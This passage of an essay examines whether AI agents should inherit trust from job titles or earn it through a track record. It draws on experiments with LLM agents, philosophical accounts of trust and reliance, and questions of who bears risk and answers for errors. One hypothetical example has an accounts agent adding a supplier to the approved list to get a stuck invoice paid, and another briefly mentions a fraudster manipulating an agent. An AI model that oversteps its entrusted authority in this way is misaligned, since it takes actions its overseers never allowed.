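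The title alone therefore changed the outcome, but mainly by changing how the agent that held it behaved. An untitled second agent tended to agree with the first, while a titled one kept to its own view, and the first agent was flexible enough to move towards it. So Choi and colleagues say that the effect does not come from ordinary agents actively deferring to authority. When GPT-4o in a titled role gave both texts the same score, which it did in 12% to 45% of cases, the other agent didn't follow it. These results support role-based trust among AI agents less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

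The effect could still be a problem for a company. If it labels one agent "chief accountant" and another "assistant", the first may dismiss the second's objections, even though both run on the same model. It is uncertain whether current models would do this, because the models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old by the standards of the field. Choi and colleagues also deliberately chose a task with no correct answer, so that agents wouldn't agree merely because one of them was right. The results therefore can't show whether the agent that gave way was making a mistake.

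### Role and record in the same experiment

Chen varied the track record and Choi and colleagues varied the role, but neither experiment included both, so they can't show what happens when the two conflict. That is the case a deployer most needs to understand. An agent with an impressive title and a poor record might keep its influence because of the title, or lose it faster because people had expected more.

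None of the studies discussed here directly compares trust based on an agent's role with trust based on its track record. *The Development of Overtrust* comes closest, with a four-week simulation that varies both a robot's reputation and its demonstrated capability. But reputation is second-hand information about a robot's track record, so the study doesn't test the effect of giving the robot a role.

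The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with Chen's game. The scripted agent could be called either "lead auditor" or "trainee" and made either reliable or unreliable, in all four combinations. If the title affected checking only in the first few games, that would suggest agents rely on roles only until they have a track record to judge. It would be more worrying if teammates took longer to start checking an unreliable lead auditor than an unreliable trainee. The mock fire suggests people may behave similarly, but showing this would have required a comparison with a robot without the sign.

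### From what people do to what they should do

How people extend trust in practice doesn't show whom a company ought to trust. All 26 people followed the emergency robot, although half of them had good reason not to. People also respond to labels, but this doesn't count against role-based trust, because a label can be a good guide. Someone in a burning building should usually follow a person in a fire officer's uniform without asking about their track record.

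Together with Goldman's point about endorsements, these findings help show when one person's trust is a reason for someone else's. In the mock fire, people followed the robot whether it had guided them well or badly, so a newcomer who saw them following it would have learned nothing about the robot. Most of Chen's capable models checked more after a failure, so a drop in their checking was some evidence of a teammate's reliability. The rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users is weaker evidence, though still of some use, and the default setting has made it less informative since August. A vendor that advertises how many customers let its agent work unsupervised should have to disclose how many of them chose that arrangement.

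Facts about how people behave can also rule out some ways of managing an agent. A company might plan to grant the accounts agent its powers because of its role and rely on the bookkeeper to withdraw them if its work gets worse. That plan assumes she will notice the decline and act on it. The evidence that people respond too slowly is thin, since it comes largely from students in a staged emergency. But automatic demotion, as in the Digital Apprentice, has few drawbacks and doesn't depend on how she feels about the agent.

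## Who bears the risk and who answers for it

Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine but can trust only someone who has a will or can make a commitment. If they are right, the accounts agent can neither inherit trust nor earn it, and a rule for promoting and demoting it is about reliance instead. This matters in practice because people who think an agent deserves trust may also come to think it deserves the blame.

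### Why philosophers separate trust from reliance

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. On her account, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to. Reliance doesn't require that confidence. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Similarly, someone who no longer trusts other shoppers not to poison the food can still rely on their fear of the security guard.

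Baier also thought that trust covers only what one person has left in another's care. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. By that standard, an agent also acts in an untrustworthy way if it adds a supplier to the approved list to get a stuck invoice paid, even if the supplier is genuine.

Katherine Hawley (2014) explained trust in terms of commitment instead of good will. In her account, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who brings food to share. If the colleague never agreed to bring lunch, you can rely on getting some without trusting the colleague to bring it. If the colleague committed to bringing tomorrow's lunch when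 the two of you discussed it, you could reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology when none arrives.

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. AI meets some conditions for trust, since people can be confident in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it feels nothing about being counted on, so it can't act from good will, and nobody can hold it morally responsible for breaking a commitment. People can only predict what it will do from its past behaviour, which Ryan calls reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer whose clean record makes him reliable but not trustworthy, because he treats his female staff well only for fear of legal sanctions.

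Ryan concludes that we should place our trust in the people and organisations behind an AI system. eBay's customers, for example, rely on its algorithms but trust the company. He wrote about systems built for narrow tasks, such as detecting fraud. Today's agents do far more, but that alone doesn't refute his argument, which doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do.

The employer example supports a broader conclusion than Ryan may want. If a company lets a new clerk make payments partly because theft would end the clerk's career, then to that extent it is also only relying on the clerk. Businesses seem to manage well with a lot of reliance, and trust in the sense used here doesn't require good will either. So the company can accept Ryan's vocabulary, but it still has to decide what should justify relying on the agent.

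Ryan's view makes it harder for an agent to inherit trust. A clerk who accepts a job takes on its commitments, including unwritten ones. An agent can receive the clerk's login and limit, but on this view it can't accept anything, so the commitments stay with the company. The agent can earn only reliance based on its past performance, which is roughly what a track record supports. The company can earn trust in the full sense by how it manages the agent, but that is trust in the company. *Trustworthy AI* says that confusing this with trust in the agent is like confusing trust in a prison system with trust in a prisoner.

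### Obligations without good will

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that these accounts of trust require too much psychology of the trusted party. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an artefact can have obligations because it has a function. A knife, for example, should cut even though it has no mind.

On this account, function has two sources. A design function comes from what the maker intended, while an etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, still exist partly because earlier knives cut well and this benefited people. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. A cancer-detecting system designed to crash whenever it sees a common kind of tumour would work as designed, but it wouldn't be trustworthy, because it would fail to recognise those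 tumours, and recognising tumours is part of why such systems continue to exist.

On this view, the accounts agent could have obligations on its first day, some from the vendor's intentions and others, perhaps, from the past success of similar software. It would inherit the duty to pay the right supplier but not the disposition to do so, and that disposition is what makes an agent trustworthy. The company would still need tests or a record to find out whether the agent has it. The history behind an etiological function differs from a track record, because decades of good accounting software may establish what this agent ought to do without showing how well it will do it.

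A function can also serve the wrong people. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) answer critics who object that YouTube's recommendation system might fulfil its function of keeping people watching while promoting conspiracy theories. They reply that the system would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. They compare it to a gang member whose boss can count on him to carry out a killing. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the people harmed. If a company builds an agent to delay every payment as long as the contract allows, the agent might be perfectly trustworthy at that, but the company's suppliers would have no reason to welcome it.

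Kelp and Simion also question the claim that machines can't betray people. If betrayal differs from disappointment only because the person was entitled to expect better, then a machine with a function can betray someone, because people can be entitled to expect better of it. Ordinary speech gives them some support, since people talk of trusting their cars and, as Viehoff (2023) notes, Google Maps and phone batteries. But even if a supplier can say that an AI agent betrayed it, the agent can't refund the money or apologise sincerely. Kelp and Simion better explain how people use the word "trust", but Ryan is right that someone other than the agent has to make amends.

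*Network of AI and trustworthy* (Song, 2023) proposes, as a compromise, that the AI be reliable and the people around it trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can still treat a group unjustly when everyone in it means well and every machine works. In a company, the buyer, the vendor and the bookkeeper might all be conscientious, but the agent might still regularly pay small foreign suppliers late because nobody was assigned to check for that.

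### The people exposed before the agent has proved itself

Suppliers probably never agreed to help establish the agent's record. If the agent gets 4% of payments wrong, it will make about 16 mistakes in its first 400. If the bookkeeper reads every payment and catches half of the errors, eight reach suppliers, compared with all 16 if the company gives the agent the clerk's full powers on the first day. In the second case, suppliers may have no warning that anything has changed, because the messages come from the same inbox under the same title. Requiring the agent to earn trust exposes fewer people to harm, but that exposure still needs to be justified.

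A company that looks only at its own losses will also end the probation too early. The earlier calculation compared a $4 review with the full loss from a bad payment. Suppose instead that a mistake on a $2,000 payment does $2,000 of damage, of which $500 falls on the company and $1,500 on a supplier that gets its money late and misses its own payroll. These are the results for a company that counts only its own share and for one that counts both:

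| Loss the company counts | Failure rate must be below | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own $500 | 0.8% | About 375 |
| The full $2,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

At a failure rate just under 0.8%, each review the company skips saves it $4 and costs its suppliers nearly $12 on average. If the company promised to compensate suppliers in full, it would bear those losses itself and have a reason to keep reviewing for longer. Compensation works less well for a patient who takes the wrong drug.

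Hospitals expose patients to trainees in a similar way. A patient in a teaching hospital can usually find out that a trainee will treat her and, outside an emergency, ask for someone else. But a frightened patient with no other hospital nearby may not feel free to refuse, so her consent protects her imperfectly. Supervision matters more in practice because a senior doctor can intervene before harm happens, whether or not the patient understands the arrangement.

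A company could give suppliers some of the same protection. It could tell them that an agent now handles payments, give them a person to call and have the bookkeeper check payments before they go out. But a small supplier that depends on the company for half its sales can hardly leave because it dislikes the agent. Its agreement would mean little, so the company should rely more on supervision and compensation than on telling suppliers about the agent.

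Hospitals can also say that patients as a group need a next generation of doctors, but the accounts agent mainly saves the company money. If suppliers also got paid sooner, it would be fairer to ask them to put up with a few early mistakes. An employee who asks an agent about medical leave is in an even weaker position, because she may not know she is talking to software and may have to plan months around the answer.

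### Whether anyone is responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. According to Ryan, Matthias thought it unfair to hold designers responsible for such a machine's actions, because nobody has enough control over those actions.

Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. Firms that sell other products have to make sure those products don't cause harm, and making a product more autonomous doesn't remove that duty. He considers the objection that such responsibility would slow progress, and accepts some delay if it makes companies more careful.

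Matthias and Ryan seem to be arguing partly about different things. Matthias's point is strongest about blame, because an engineer who tested an agent carefully and couldn't have foreseen that it would misread the invoice may not deserve any. Ryan's point is strongest about who must repair the damage. The company couldn't have predicted that mistake either, but it chose to let software pay up to $5,000 without review, and it kept the savings. That seems enough to make it owe the supplier compensation, whether or not anybody deserves blame.

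The gap is harder to close inside the company. The National Law Review article tells employers to make clear that responsibility falls on the employee who deployed the agent for a task, even if the agent sits above that employee on the organisation chart. This is reasonable when the employee asks an agent for a report and can read it before sending it, but much less so when she supervises 50 accounts agents that each make 20 payments a day. At three minutes a payment, reading them all would take her 50 hours a day and reading a random tenth would take five, so her employer would be making her responsible for payments she had no time to check.

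Surveys suggest that many employees don't know who is responsible. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in Britain and the United States by Asana, which sells work-management software. A third had no idea whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. A 2025 report from the Wharton business school found that a third of large firms had no individual role accountable for AI. ITPro treats the second finding as support for the first, but they measure different things. A firm might have no chief AI officer but still name a manager for every agent, or it might have a chief AI officer but never have told its staff whom to contact. Neither figure measures how often a mistake went uncorrected because nobody was responsible for it.

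Managing agents may become a more common job. ITPro quotes a 2025 blog post in which a Microsoft executive wrote that 36% of leaders expected their teams to be managing agents within five years. Microsoft sells agents, and the figure is a forecast. Among the knowledge workers in Asana's survey who already managed agents, six in ten said that "confidently wrong outputs" made their jobs harder.

Separating who does the work from who answers for it can make responsibility clearer. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a table based on RACI, a management method that sorts the parties to a task into those responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible party does the work and the accountable one answers for the result. For example, an agent could handle a $3,000 payment while a named finance manager answered for it. Whoever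 answers for the result also needs to be able to find out what happened. Alexander Feick of the security firm eSentire told ITPro that companies should be able to reconstruct who or what started an action, what evidence it relied on, what it changed and which checks it passed.

A role can help an outsider find someone to hold to account. A supplier who gets an email from "Accounts Payable" knows which company and department to complain to about a mistake, even without knowing which clerk or program made it. Similarly, Ryan writes that an airline passenger who gets poor service can resent the airline without blaming any particular employee.

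It is harder to establish who answers for an error when the agent is presented as an invented person. If an email comes from "Daniel Reed, Accounts Manager", the supplier will naturally reply to Daniel, so a complaint may go to the agent that made the error. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt accuse some firms of marketing their AI as trustworthy while claiming it is beyond its creators' control. A deployer could similarly use a job title to give an agent's instructions authority, then call the agent mere software when it gets something wrong, much as Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot.

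### Names, titles and well-placed trust

Some designers want an agent's name to win trust. Mo and colleagues advise choosing one that is easy to remember and pronounce and has some cultural significance, because it can help an agent make a good first impression. They list polite smiles and direct eye contact as other ways to do this. Their advice is part of a proposed framework, and they didn't test whether it works with AI agents. The trust game described earlier gives reason to doubt it, since players trusted "jdrx894" more than "Michael".

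If a friendly name did increase trust, it would do so equally for a careful agent and a careless one. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that people can trust deceivers and fail to trust those who deserve it. The aim should therefore be to place trust well rather than simply to increase it. A name that makes suppliers less likely to question a strange request will save some time when the request is genuine, but cost money when a fraudster has manipulated the agent.

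Too little trust also does harm. Kelp and Simion argue that AI systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, so patients who refuse to trust them may suffer. A designer could fairly defend a warm voice as a way to help such patients accept good advice, but it would also help them accept bad advice. A published error rate for patients like them would at least give them a reason to trust the system.

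Job titles are riskier than first names for AI agents. A supplier dealing with "Finance Director" rather than "Daniel" may assume that the agent can approve a discount and that somebody qualified is making the decision. A plain label such as "automated payments assistant" is less likely to mislead the supplier. Adding the agent's limit and the name of the person who answers for it would be more useful still.

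### The charge of a double standard

A company seems to apply a double standard if it lets a new clerk pay invoices on Monday morning but makes an equally accurate agent wait until people have reviewed 400 of its payments. If both would make the same number of mistakes, the extra reviews take 20 hours of the company's time and don't protect anyone in particular. Suppliers may also lose if the agent would have paid them faster. People can object on the grounds that equal risks call for equal precautions, without believing that machines deserve trust in Baier's sense.

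Many employers put new clerks on probation, and a sensible manager checks a new clerk's first payments, but comparisons between clerks and agents often leave this out. A clerk also has a career to lose, and clerks are less likely than copies of an agent to make the same mistake. These differences in risk can justify different precautions for clerks and agents even when their average error rates are the same.

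Calling the two "equally able" also assumes that somebody has measured both. The company has a rough idea of what a clerk with a bookkeeping qualification and two references will do, because it has employed similar clerks before. For the agent, it may have only the vendor's test. The company can reasonably ask for more evidence about the less familiar candidate, but it should ask for less as it gains experience with agents.

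None of this justifies holding an agent to whatever standard a company likes. Reviewing every payment an agent makes but none of the clerk's is hard to defend if the agent works alone with the same supervisor, limits and daily account check, and a fair sample of payments shows that its errors are no more frequent or serious than the clerk's. The same objection applies to the rates at which Utah requires the AI to agree with physicians, if physicians agree with each other less often. The state could settle this by having a second physician review the same requests without seeing the first one's answers, then holding the AI to the rate at which the two physicians agree.

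The double standard can also favor the agent. A company might check a new clerk's references, watch her first month and limit her to small payments, then give an agent the full $5,000 on its first day because the software came configured for the job. The company's suppliers would have more reason to object to that than the vendor has to object to probation.
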